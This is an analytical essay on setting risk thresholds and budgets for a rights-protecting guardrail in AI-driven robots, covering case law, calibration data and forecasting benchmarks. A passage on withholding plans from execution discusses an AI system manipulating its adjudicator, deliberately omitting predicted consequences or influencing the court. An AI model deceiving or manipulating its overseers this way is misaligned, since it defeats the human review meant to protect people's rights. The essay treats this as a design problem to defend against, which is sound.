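With B = 0.01, n = 10,000 and half the budget set aside for δ, p has to be 0.0000005, or one in two million. τ can equal p if the estimates are calibrated, but it has to be one in 20 million if the true risk may be up to ten times the estimate. Issuing a new certificate every week would use up the budget quickly, because the chance that at least one of 52 independent certificates at 95% confidence is false can be 93%.

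The budget also depends on how many robots it covers. If each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance per year of violating a right, about ten will do so in an average year. Holding the whole fleet's risk to 1% would require thresholds about a thousand times lower.

A fixed threshold leaves much of the risk budget unused, since most plans fall far below it. An operator could instead subtract the upper limit on each plan's risk from what remains of the budget. In the example, 9,999 plans with a risk of 0.00000001 each would use only about 0.0001 of the available 0.005. The operator could use the rest for an urgent delivery across a crowded square. But a robot that has used up its budget by November must refuse plans that it would have accepted in March.

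An account also prevents a planner from evading the limit by splitting a plan. Under the fixed threshold, a plan with a risk of 0.001 could pass if it were split into 2,000 steps with a risk of 0.0000005 each. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds a similar flaw in moral rules that ignore small probabilities. If the cut-off is 0.003, such a rule forbids a commander to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside. But it allows the test if the missile has a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 civilians and a 0.002 chance of instead hitting one with 101. Adding up the risks would rule out both tests.

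### Targets in aviation and nuclear safety

Aircraft designers already divide a risk budget this way. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, AMC 25.1309, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by system failures. This gives a budget of one serious accident per ten million flight hours for all systems together. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, an admittedly arbitrary number, so each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

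The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers set targets for severe core damage at nuclear power plants in their report INSAG-12 (1999). Bajgar and Horenovsky add road traffic as an imperfect example of a risk society tolerates in practice. The table converts these figures to yearly rates, assuming an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Event | Rate per machine per year |
|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner (target) | 0.000003 |
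| All such conditions in an airliner (target) | 0.0003 |
| Severe core damage in an existing reactor (target) | 0.0001 |
| Severe core damage in a new reactor (target) | 0.00001 |
| Road deaths per vehicle in the United States, 2018 (actual) | 0.00013 |

Over a year, the risk budget for all of an airliner's systems is three times looser than the target for an existing reactor, even though aviation's figure of one in a billion sounds far stricter than the reactor figure of one in ten thousand. A threshold for rights violations is just as hard to interpret unless we know whether it applies per plan, per robot or per person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals include a limit per person, under which a reactor may add at most 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents.

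These numbers cannot simply be copied, because many road deaths violate nobody's rights, and Bajgar and Horenovsky expect that advanced AI may achieve rates orders of magnitude lower. Engineers can calculate very small risks from the failure rates of parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each once in n cases, both fail only once in n² cases. Two guardrails that each miss one violation in a thousand would both miss only one in a million if their misses were independent. But if both learned from the same court decisions, they would probably miss many of the same violations.

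### Can two permitted acts be forbidden together?

Philosophers who regard rights as inviolable have struggled to justify any threshold of acceptable risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considers whether people might be allowed to violate rights if they pay full compensation. He imagines telling someone, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promising $2,000 if it happens. The person would spend the month in fear. If assault were generally allowed on these terms, many people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them. Being told that their car might be taken would cause people much less anxiety. Risk can therefore harm people even if no violation follows, and some rights may need lower thresholds than others. But Nozick saw no principled way for the natural-rights tradition to determine which probabilities are too high.

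Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, lists three options. Forbidding every risk of a violation makes action impossible, because any act might break a promise you have forgotten. Forbidding only acts that are certain to be violations makes the prohibition useless, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose risk exceeds a threshold t, but Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that thresholds lead to contradictions.

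In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a marksman can stop them. The marksman may shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person, and cannot tell whether each skier is innocent. Suppose that t is 0.1 and each skier has an independent 0.09 chance of being innocent. The rule then permits each shot, considered on its own. But shooting both skiers carries a 0.17 chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the rule forbids doing both.

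Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, examines two replies. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answer that rights belong to individuals, and that neither skier faces more than a 0.09 chance of having their rights violated. Nobody faces the combined chance of 0.17. Lee-Stronach objects that the same puzzle arises when one patient needs three treatments, each with a risk just below t. Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, proposes eliminating every option above the threshold, including combinations, and then choosing the best of the rest. Under this rule, the marksman would shoot only one skier. Lee-Stronach's counterexample is a doctor who must treat thirty patients, each with a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance for drug B. Each patient is harmed by the drug they don't respond to. Giving everyone drug A is clearly best, but it has a 96% chance of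 harming somebody, so the rule eliminates it along with every alternative.

A yearly budget works like Hawley's rule applied to everything the robot does in a year, and it removes the contradiction. Smith and Jackson's puzzle applies the same limit to one shot and to two, whereas the budget sets a small limit for each plan and a much larger one for the year's total. Two plans just below τ are therefore well within the total. A conflict arises only when the budget runs out. The next plan is then forbidden because of the earlier ones, but its permission always depended on what the robot had already done.

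Huemer rejects limits on cumulative risk. Suppose the chance of ever convicting an innocent person must stay below 0.1, and a court convicts only defendants whose chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that. A million trials could still convict up to 100 innocent people, so the limit would forbid almost any criminal justice system. This is a strong argument against limiting the chance of even one violation in a whole society. A regulator could instead allow a number of violations that grows with the number of robots. Someone who believes that rights must never be knowingly violated could not accept this, but Bajgar and Horenovsky can, because they treat even an absolute prohibition as a rule with a very high but finite penalty, which planners can multiply by the probability of a violation.

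Huemer also asks whose risks should count. If every jury had its own risk budget, one that had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next trial, while a new jury needed only 95%. Similarly, if every robot had its own budget, one would cross a courtyard that another refused to cross, only because of the risks each had taken last month.

A fixed threshold per plan avoids this, but it then matters what counts as one plan. Two deliveries on the same trip might together exceed a threshold that each would stay under on a separate trip. Smith and Jackson raise the same problem with a marksman who can kill both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, replies that this still involves two choices, which should be judged separately. But he concedes the strange consequence that the marksman may shoot both with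 one bullet only if it is also possible to shoot them separately.

A budget for the total risk also doesn't limit how much of it falls on any one person, so the robot could stay within the budget by taking all its risks with the same family. A limit per person would prevent that, but it cannot replace the limit on the total. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting one man or by destroying one of ten cities at random. The shot has a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Destroying a city is certain to kill a million innocent people, but exposes each inhabitant of the ten cities to a risk of only 10%. With t set at 10%, a limit per person forbids the shot and allows the attack on the city. A guardrail therefore needs both limits. In cases like the thirty patients, they may rule out every option, and the guardrail would then have to ask a human.

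Barrington defends a rule that closely resembles the guardrail combined with a penalty. It discards every act whose expected violations are too serious, then chooses the best of the others, counting any risk they still carry against them. If killing one person counts as −10 million and the limit is −1,000, an act may carry at most a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing one person or a 1-in-20,000 risk of killing two. (The thesis gives 1 in 5,000 for two, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Unlike a threshold on q alone, this limit permits a lower probability when the possible violation is more serious.

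None of these rules determines the threshold. Tarsney derives a threshold of 0.5 for simple choices between a safe option and a risky but more attractive one, because at that level of risk the safe option is at least as likely as the risky one to reach any given level of overall value. But Tarsney admits that a judge should not convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, so 0.5 can only be an upper limit on acceptable thresholds. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice to collective deliberation. That seems appropriate for rights too, because the threshold determines how many violations a society will accept in return for the benefits of AI.

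### When the risk itself is the violation

In human rights law, exposing someone to a risk can itself be a violation. *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989) concerned a German man whom Britain planned to extradite to Virginia on murder charges. The European Court of Human Rights held that extradition would violate the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, because he faced a "real risk" of a long wait on death row. Britain extradited him only after assurances that he would not face the death penalty, so the treatment the court feared never happened.

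In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the deportation to Tunisia of a man whom Italy suspected of terrorism. The British government, which intervened, wanted the court to weigh the risk of ill-treatment against the danger he posed. It also argued that he should have to show that ill-treatment was more likely than not. The court rejected both arguments. A real risk can therefore be below 50%, but the court did not say how far below.

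*Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) shows that a state can fail to prevent a killing without violating the right to life. A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police should have protected them. The court asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable measures. It found no violation.

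These rulings change what the module has to predict. Let h be the probability that a plan leads to ill-treatment. If the adjudicator treats any risk above some level ρ as a real risk, then V = 1 whenever h exceeds ρ, even if no ill-treatment follows. For example, a robot might plan to reveal a refugee's address to somebody who has a 0.2 chance of attacking the refugee. If there is a 0.7 chance that the adjudicator would consider this a real risk, the correct estimate of the probability of a violation is about 0.7, not 0.2. A calibration set that records only attacks would make 0.2 look accurate, because attacks would follow in about a fifth of such cases.

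The wording in *Osman* could also make the module's own estimate evidence of what the operator knew. A developer might then prefer a module that reports low numbers or keeps no records, although the phrase "ought to have known" limits how much ignorance would help. All three cases concern states, so it is uncertain how far an adjudicator for AI would follow them. *Osman* also concerns a duty to protect people from others, which goes beyond negative rights. *Soering* is closer to the proposal, because the state's own act would have exposed the person to the risk.

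## Can court decisions supply the truth against which the estimates are checked?

Checking calibration requires plans with known outcomes, where an outcome is a ruling by the adjudicator. The richest public source of such rulings is the European Court of Human Rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky count more than 60,000 judgments in its database, HUDOC. Each judgment describes what happened and states which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, if any, the court found the state to have violated.

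### Predicting the court's rulings

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first attempt to predict these rulings by machine. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that the program classified 79% of 584 cases correctly, in a sample where half the cases were violations, and that critics who applied similar methods to larger datasets got consistently lower accuracy. It also reports that Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras reached up to 82% in 2019 with neural networks and 11,000 cases.

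These programs read the facts as presented in the judgment, which the court writes after hearing both sides. Most studies that claim to predict rulings therefore only classify rulings already made, as Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues pointed out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that makes real forecasts, using summaries that the court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before it decides.

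*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such hindsight helps in predicting the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal claims from short summaries of the judgments. A language model went through 5,000 three-word phrases and flagged 200 that might give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers then trained simple classifiers with and without these phrases. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average the performance on wins, losses and other outcomes.

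| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases except the flagged ones | 61.6 |
| Legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |

The flagged phrases alone outperformed the experts, yet removing them barely reduced performance. The second result offers limited reassurance because the remaining phrases may also contain hindsight. When a law professor checked 30 of the language model's labels, the professor and the model agreed on only 53%. Watson and colleagues also report that accuracy on Strasbourg cases fell when researchers used documents from before the judgment, although those documents may lack facts that the court later relied on. A robot's description of its own plan contains no hindsight, so a module that looks well calibrated on judgments may do worse on plans.

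Another problem is that current language models may remember the cases. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, noticed this in early experiments, so they used only judgments on freedom of expression published since April 2025. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, the facts of 22 such cases. With no legal guidance, it predicted 18 rulings correctly. With an expert's step-by-step instructions, it wrote more thorough assessments but predicted only 17 correctly. Always answering "violation" would also have given 17 correct predictions. The sample is tiny, and about half the cases may still have been in the training data, but even so the model showed almost no ability to recognise lawful restrictions.

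In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate the probability of a violation in 200 Strasbourg cases, half of them violations. Given one case with a violation and one without, Claude would rate the violation as more likely 83% of the time and GPT-5.5 85% of the time. A program that only counted words would do so 84% of the time. The expected calibration errors were 0.16 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5. Some of this error may come from the sample, since a model that expected the court's usual, higher rate of violations would overestimate the risk. But we can't tell from errors of this size whether a module can distinguish a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.01.

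### How confidence compares with the judges' votes

Judges sometimes disagree about the law even when they agree on the facts. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the votes in about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Because an applicant can allege violations of several articles, they counted each pair of a case and an alleged article separately, for a total of 17,604. The judges split on about 7% of these pairs. In about 60% of the split votes by seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented.

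They trained LegalBERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, on cases up to 2016 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. They measured its expected calibration error, based on its confidence in whichever answer it chose. They also measured its distance from the votes, which is the gap between its probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one. If the model's probability is 0.9 and four of seven judges found a violation, the distance is 0.33.

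| Version of the model | Calibration error, unanimous | Calibration error, split | Distance from votes, unanimous | Distance from votes, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The original model was badly overconfident, especially when the judges disagreed. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds of every estimate by the same number, chosen on separate cases. Here that number was about 5.5, which turns an estimate of 0.99 into 0.70 and an estimate of 0.001 into 0.22. An estimate would have to start below one in 30 quadrillion to end up at 0.001. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would therefore block practically everything after this correction, even though the average calibration error is now small.

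The correction also moved the estimates further from the votes in unanimous cases, where the share of votes is always 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models remain misaligned with the judges. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. Suppose a model gives an estimate of 0.8 for each of a group of unanimous cases, and the court finds a violation in 80% of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on these cases, but its average distance from the votes is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The distance also depends on how well the model separates violations from non-violations. On split votes, the correction seems to help mainly because it pushes estimates towards 0.5, although most split votes are lopsided.

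Training the model on vote shares instead of rulings hardly changed either measure. It slightly improved predictions for split cases from 2016 and 2017 but worsened them for split cases in the later test set. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have changed in between, since a question that divides judges one year may be settled a few years later.

### Should a 4–3 ruling count as 1 or as 4/7?

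If a chamber finds a violation by four votes to three, the label V = 1 records its ruling. But a slightly different panel might have ruled the other way, so one could instead record the share of judges who found a violation, which is 4/7, or 0.57. Neither label is the chance that a new panel would find a violation. One can estimate that chance by assuming that seven new judges vote independently, each with a 4/7 probability of finding a violation.

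| Votes for and against a violation | Ruling | Share of votes | Chance that a new panel finds a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 4–3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 1–6 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real judges influence each other and seven votes are too few to estimate reliably how likely a judge is to find a violation. It still shows why vote shares are unsuitable for checking a guardrail. A single dissent finding a violation would count as a risk of 0.14, far above any sensible threshold, although a new panel would very rarely agree with the dissenter.

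Calibration should therefore use the rulings. Recording a close ruling as 1 doesn't require the module to have been certain of it, because calibration concerns the rate over many rulings. The votes are still useful for deciding when to be cautious. Bajgar and Horenovsky want systems to avoid behaviour that any part of the adjudication system might consider a violation, and a 3–4 vote shows that some judges did consider it one.

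The records contain mistakes too. Xu and colleagues found wrong information about violations for about 2% of the pairs in their training data. That error rate is a serious problem for a threshold of 0.001. If 2% of violations and 2% of non-violations in a calibration set were mislabeled, a group of plans with a true violation rate of 0.001 would appear to have a rate of about 0.021.

### Why litigated cases differ from everyday plans

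The court found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 test cases from which Saka drew the sample. The plans of a usable delivery robot would violate rights far less often. Cases reach judgment only if somebody complains and the complaint survives the earlier stages, so the datasets leave out trips on which nothing happened. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) quotes the court as reporting more than 50,000 new applications a year, several times the number of cases in these datasets.

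Findings of no violation are rare in court, but they matter most for a guardrail, which has to recognise plans that violate nobody's rights. Saka tried to limit the error rate among confident predictions to 5%, with 95% confidence, separately for violations and non-violations. In repeated random splits of the 1,000 cases, the error rate for non-violations exceeded the limit 46% of the time, because there were too few of them.

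The defendants in Strasbourg are also all states, and many cases concern prisons, deportations or slow courts. Bajgar and Horenovsky also recommend learning from criminal law, which is closer to the conduct of a robot, but its defendants are still people and companies. Even in Strasbourg, similar facts can lead to different rulings. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) notes that the court may stress the failures of national authorities and find a violation, or stress their efforts and find none.

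Court cases also test only part of the estimate, because the court has already established what happened. A module could predict every ruling from the established facts and still be badly calibrated on plans because it predicts their consequences poorly.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A standard formula adjusts estimates from one population to another with a different base rate. Let π₁ be the base rate among court cases and π₂ the base rate among everyday plans. The odds of a violation are q/(1 − q), and

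new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)].

Suppose a module is calibrated on court cases, where π₁ = 0.898, and that one in a thousand everyday plans violates a right, so π₂ = 0.001. The module outputs 0.5 for a new plan, which means odds of 1. The base-rate odds are about 8.8 in court and 0.001 in everyday life, so the corrected odds are 0.001/8.8, and the corrected estimate is about 0.0001. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would approve the plan.

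The formula assumes that violations look the same in both populations, and that non-violations do too. The second assumption is badly wrong. A non-violation in Strasbourg is a serious dispute that the state won, whereas most harmless deliveries don't resemble a dispute. Suppose that every violation among everyday plans resembles a court case, but only one in a thousand harmless plans does. A million plans then include 1,000 violations and 999 harmless plans that look like disputes. The base rate among these 1,999 plans is about 0.5, compared with 0.001 among all plans. Using 0.5 for π₂ gives a corrected estimate of 0.10, about 900 times the estimate that 0.001 gives, and the guardrail therefore blocks the plan.

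The correction also requires knowing π₂, the share of everyday plans that violate a right. If that share is one in a hundred, the first calculation gives 0.001 instead of 0.0001. Court records can't supply π₂ because they omit violations that nobody noticed, that the victims couldn't afford to litigate, or that the parties settled privately.

An experiment by Saka shows how a mistaken base rate can distort estimates. Language models scored each paragraph of a case for how strongly it suggested a violation, and a formula combined the scores. The formula treated 0.898 as the neutral score because that was the base rate in the court's data, but the models had not used that scale. In one case, national courts had refused to hear an elderly man's claim to be a child's father because he had brought it too late. Claude scored all nine paragraphs above 0.5 and the whole case at 0.70. But several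 paragraph scores were below 0.898, so the formula counted them as evidence against a violation and arrived at 0.12, although the court had found a violation. Across the 200 cases, the formula, together with a second method of combining scores, raised Claude's calibration error from 0.16 to 0.46.

### Blocked plans have no outcomes

A developer could record the outcomes of the robot's own plans instead of relying on court cases, but only approved plans have outcomes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the guardrail blocks 10,000 plans because it estimates the risk of each at 0.01, when the true risk is 0.0001, it prevents about one violation and 9,999 harmless deliveries. The records won't show that the estimates were too high, because the blocked plans were never carried out.

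The outcomes of approved plans are also incomplete, because not every victim complains. Missing complaints make a correct guardrail look too cautious, whereas the missing outcomes of blocked plans hide excessive caution. Suppose that 100,000 approved plans lead to 100 violations, but only one victim in twenty complains. The records then show five violations, and correct estimates seem twenty times too high. A developer who lowered the estimates to match the records would let the guardrail approve plans with twenty times the permitted risk.

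In other fields, one could carry out some blocked plans at random to see what happens, but with rights this would mean knowingly exposing people to violations. If 1,000 plans each with a true risk of 0.2 were carried out, about 200 would violate a right.

### Judging plans that nobody carries out

Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest a procedure that could provide some of the missing outcomes, although they designed it for a different problem. A system that wants favourable rulings has an incentive to manipulate the adjudicator. They adapt an idea from Armstrong and O'Rorke, who proposed AI systems that answer questions but sometimes keep the answer hidden, so that it cannot influence the events used to grade it. For plans, the procedure would work as follows:

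1. The system proposes a plan and predicts its consequences.
2. A random draw decides whether the system carries it out.
3. If it does, people compare the prediction with what happens.
4. If it does not, a later and more capable adjudicator judges the plan from its predicted consequences.

The procedure splits the risk estimate into parts that are easier to check. In the courtyard plan, the robot has a 0.02 chance of filming a recognisable resident at home. There is a 0.5 chance that the right covers such footage, and if it does, the adjudicator finds the filming unjustified 30% of the time. In 1,000 completed crossings, the robot should film about 20 residents, and its recordings would show if the number were 200. To check the legal part, the system could generate many possible outcomes of the withheld crossings, and the adjudicator could judge 100 in which the robot films someone. The adjudicator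 would find about 30 violations if the right covers the footage and none if it does not. By contrast, the 1,000 completed crossings would lead to only about three violations on average, and perhaps nobody would complain.

The most likely result of almost every crossing is that the robot films nobody, so an adjudicator who saw only that result would find no violation and learn nothing about the risk. Sampling outcomes in proportion to the system's own probabilities would avoid this problem, but only the results of plans that go ahead can show that those probabilities are wrong.

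The same approach could extend to blocked plans. An adjudicator could find that the module had interpreted a right too strictly, without anyone carrying out the plan. But nobody could check whether the predicted consequences were correct. If the module blocks a plan because it wrongly predicts a collision, the adjudicator will agree that the collision would be a violation and miss the error in the prediction.

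An adjudicator can also overlook whatever the system fails to predict. If residents stop meeting in the courtyard because of the cameras, and the prediction omits this, the verdict on a withheld plan will not account for it. This is a serious weakness because the original reason for relying on rights was that AI systems may act in ways nobody foresaw. A manipulative system could leave out such consequences deliberately. Bajgar and Horenovsky observe that even courts describe the facts in ways that favour the ruling they are leaning towards, and suggest that the system might write the case for both the prosecution and the defence.

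Withholding a plan also stops only that plan from influencing the adjudicator. The system's other plans still go ahead, and some might change who sits on the court or what its members believe. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard this as an open problem. A later adjudicator may be harder to deceive, but it may understand the right differently, in which case its rulings would not show whether the estimate was correct under the law at the time.

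### Labels from experts and language models

Official adjudicators could hear only a small minority of plans, so Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private firms to supply most of the training data, much as lawyers advise clients on what a court would decide. Recent benchmarks give some idea of how reliable such substitutes for official rulings are.

The largest test of whether language models can supply such labels is *UDHRBench* (2026), which contains 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts judged whether 4,496 answers from four chatbots were compatible with the declaration. Their agreement was high, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answers that conflicted with rights seldom rejected them openly and usually appealed to efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality. A language model acting as judge scored 89.8%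 at reproducing the experts' labels. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, a model matched human labels for 91% of 150 answers, and most of its errors were on answers that people also disagreed about.

These results suggest that language models could sort obvious cases cheaply, but the models are far from accurate enough to check small risks. Suppose a judge, human or artificial, recognises every violation but wrongly flags 1% of harmless plans. Among 100,000 plans with a true violation rate of 0.001, the judge would correctly flag 100 plans and wrongly flag 999. A more careful adjudicator could review all 1,099, but if the first judge had also missed some violations, this review would not find them.

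The benchmarks also don't measure the probability of an adverse ruling. *UDHRBench* assesses what chatbots write, and *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* uses 1,152 scenarios to test whether models approve of actions that limit a right. A model may approve of an action that a court would forbid. Thais and colleagues come closer to legal practice, but they deliberately ask models to propose remedies rather than give a final verdict, partly because their scenarios contain too little detail to determine whether a violation occurred, and with what certainty. The remedies were also hard to grade. When two people rated 40 answers as adequate or inadequate, their agreement score was 0.02, barely better than chance.

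## How well calibrated are current AI systems when they report a small risk?

The best AI systems now forecast real events about as well as expert humans, but they often give rare events probabilities that are several times too high. In a rights module, this would make the guardrail block harmless plans. The same systems tend to be overconfident about their own answers and chances of success, which is more dangerous because it leads them to underestimate the risk that a plan will go wrong.

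### Forecasts of rare events

A real event happens once or not at all, so we can't directly observe its probability. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. They run a city-building game to a certain year, give a language model a written report on the city, and ask how likely various events are over the next few years. They replay the game 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers and count how often each event occurs.

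Twenty-four models answered 940 questions about events with a true probability of at most 5%. The true probabilities averaged 0.015, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. In a strategy game, their average forecasts ranged from 0.13 to 0.34 for events with an average true probability of 0.02. More capable models overestimated less in the city game, but every model overestimated.

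Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some of this gap, because Lee and colleagues selected the questions by their true probability. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but the chance of a large fire is 0.01 in one and 0.09 in the other. A calibrated model would answer 0.05 for both. If the test keeps only the rare event, that answer is five times the true probability. Missing information does not explain the whole gap, though, because eight of the 24 models did worse on the city's rare events than a forecast that repeated how often similar events occurred in other cities. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the size of the bias depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

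Evidence from real events is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models tend to avoid extreme probabilities even when they are given prediction market odds close to 0% or 100%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance. But models could be well calibrated across that range as a whole and still be wrong by a factor of ten on risks near 0.1%.

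Although the models tested by Lee and colleagues overestimated the chance of rare yes-or-no events, they underestimated how large a quantity might become. The models were asked for percentiles, such as the value that an outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. Outcomes in the strategy game exceeded that value 56% of the time when forecast 150 turns ahead. Historical measles case counts in the United States exceeded it 82% of the time when forecast 20 weeks ahead. If a robot's filming becomes unlawful only once it captures many people, underestimating that number could make the estimated risk of a violation too low.

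Much smaller probabilities require different methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In each event, a small language model ranks a particular word or symbol as the most likely next output. Random sampling would almost never produce such an event, so they split the path to it into stages. If one in ten cases reaches the first stage, and one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth stage is one in a million, although no single step is rare.

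The staged method was usually more accurate than the best existing one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the existing method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the preferable error for a guardrail. However, staging requires a precise definition of the event and a score for how close a case is to it, and nobody has a score for how close a plan is to violating a right.

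### Comparison with human forecasters

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of how well AI systems and people forecast real events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on a leaderboard run by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

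Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters usually see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they were shown. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 50. They scored 68.1 with the price, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also found that models with access to prices converge on the crowd's view without reliably beating it. A rights module would have no market price to use, because no market covers questions such as whether tomorrow's courtyard crossing will violate a right.

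*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested models on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. The models could search only material published before that date and could not see market prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error of 0.058 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 0.110, although the two were almost equally accurate. On the 54 questions with a market price, the leading models did about as well as the market. GPT-6 Astra comes close to superforecasters, whose typical calibration error is 0.03 to 0.05 according to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025).

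These results are good for ordinary forecasting but provide little evidence about how well the models estimate the risk of rare violations. The answer was yes for 62% of Wang and colleagues' questions, and an average error of 0.058 is 58 times a threshold of 0.001. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5, even when they could search.

### Confidence in their own answers

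Models are often overconfident on hard questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reported that most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. *HLE-Verified* (2026) measured an error of 56% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the error fell to 49% after the researchers revised faulty questions. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74% to 45%, so mistakes in those questions had caused much of the model's apparent overconfidence on them.

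On another test, in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident on average, but only about 82% of its answers were right. It therefore put the risk of error at about 2% when the actual rate was about 18%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried. Both companies have since released newer versions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that five of 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and honestly reports a 25% chance of being right.

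Two common ways to get a probability from a language model are to ask it to state a number and to read off the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the two methods on about 1,400 texts that six open models had to classify as harmful or harmless. For every model, the stated numbers had a lower calibration error (0.04 to 0.19) than the word probabilities (0.13 to 0.37). But the word probabilities were better at picking out the answers most likely to be wrong. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to express a risk of 0.001.

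Reinforcement learning could improve or worsen calibration, depending on the reward. If a system gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, its stated confidence does not affect its reward, so training does not correct it. Another option is a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (q − V)². Here q is the reported probability, and V is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. This reward is highest on average when the system reports the true probability, but reporting 0.001 when the true risk is 0.01 lowers it by only 0.000081 on average. With a logarithmic reward, which is log q if the event occurs and log(1 − q) if it does not, the same mistake lowers the average reward by about 0.014, roughly 170 times as much. Training would also need many rare events with known probabilities. Lee and colleagues suggest that simulated worlds could supply them, but nobody has tested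 whether what a model learns there carries over to real events. Wang and colleagues tested StartLux-Decision 27B, whose developers used reinforcement learning to calibrate its probabilities. Without searching for information, it did about as well as a constant forecast of 0.5.

### Safety classifiers

The existing systems most similar to a rights guardrail are the classifiers that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. These guard models output a probability that a text is unsafe, and the operator blocks texts above some threshold. They judge existing text against a content policy, whereas a rights module must predict what a plan will do and how an adjudicator would rule.

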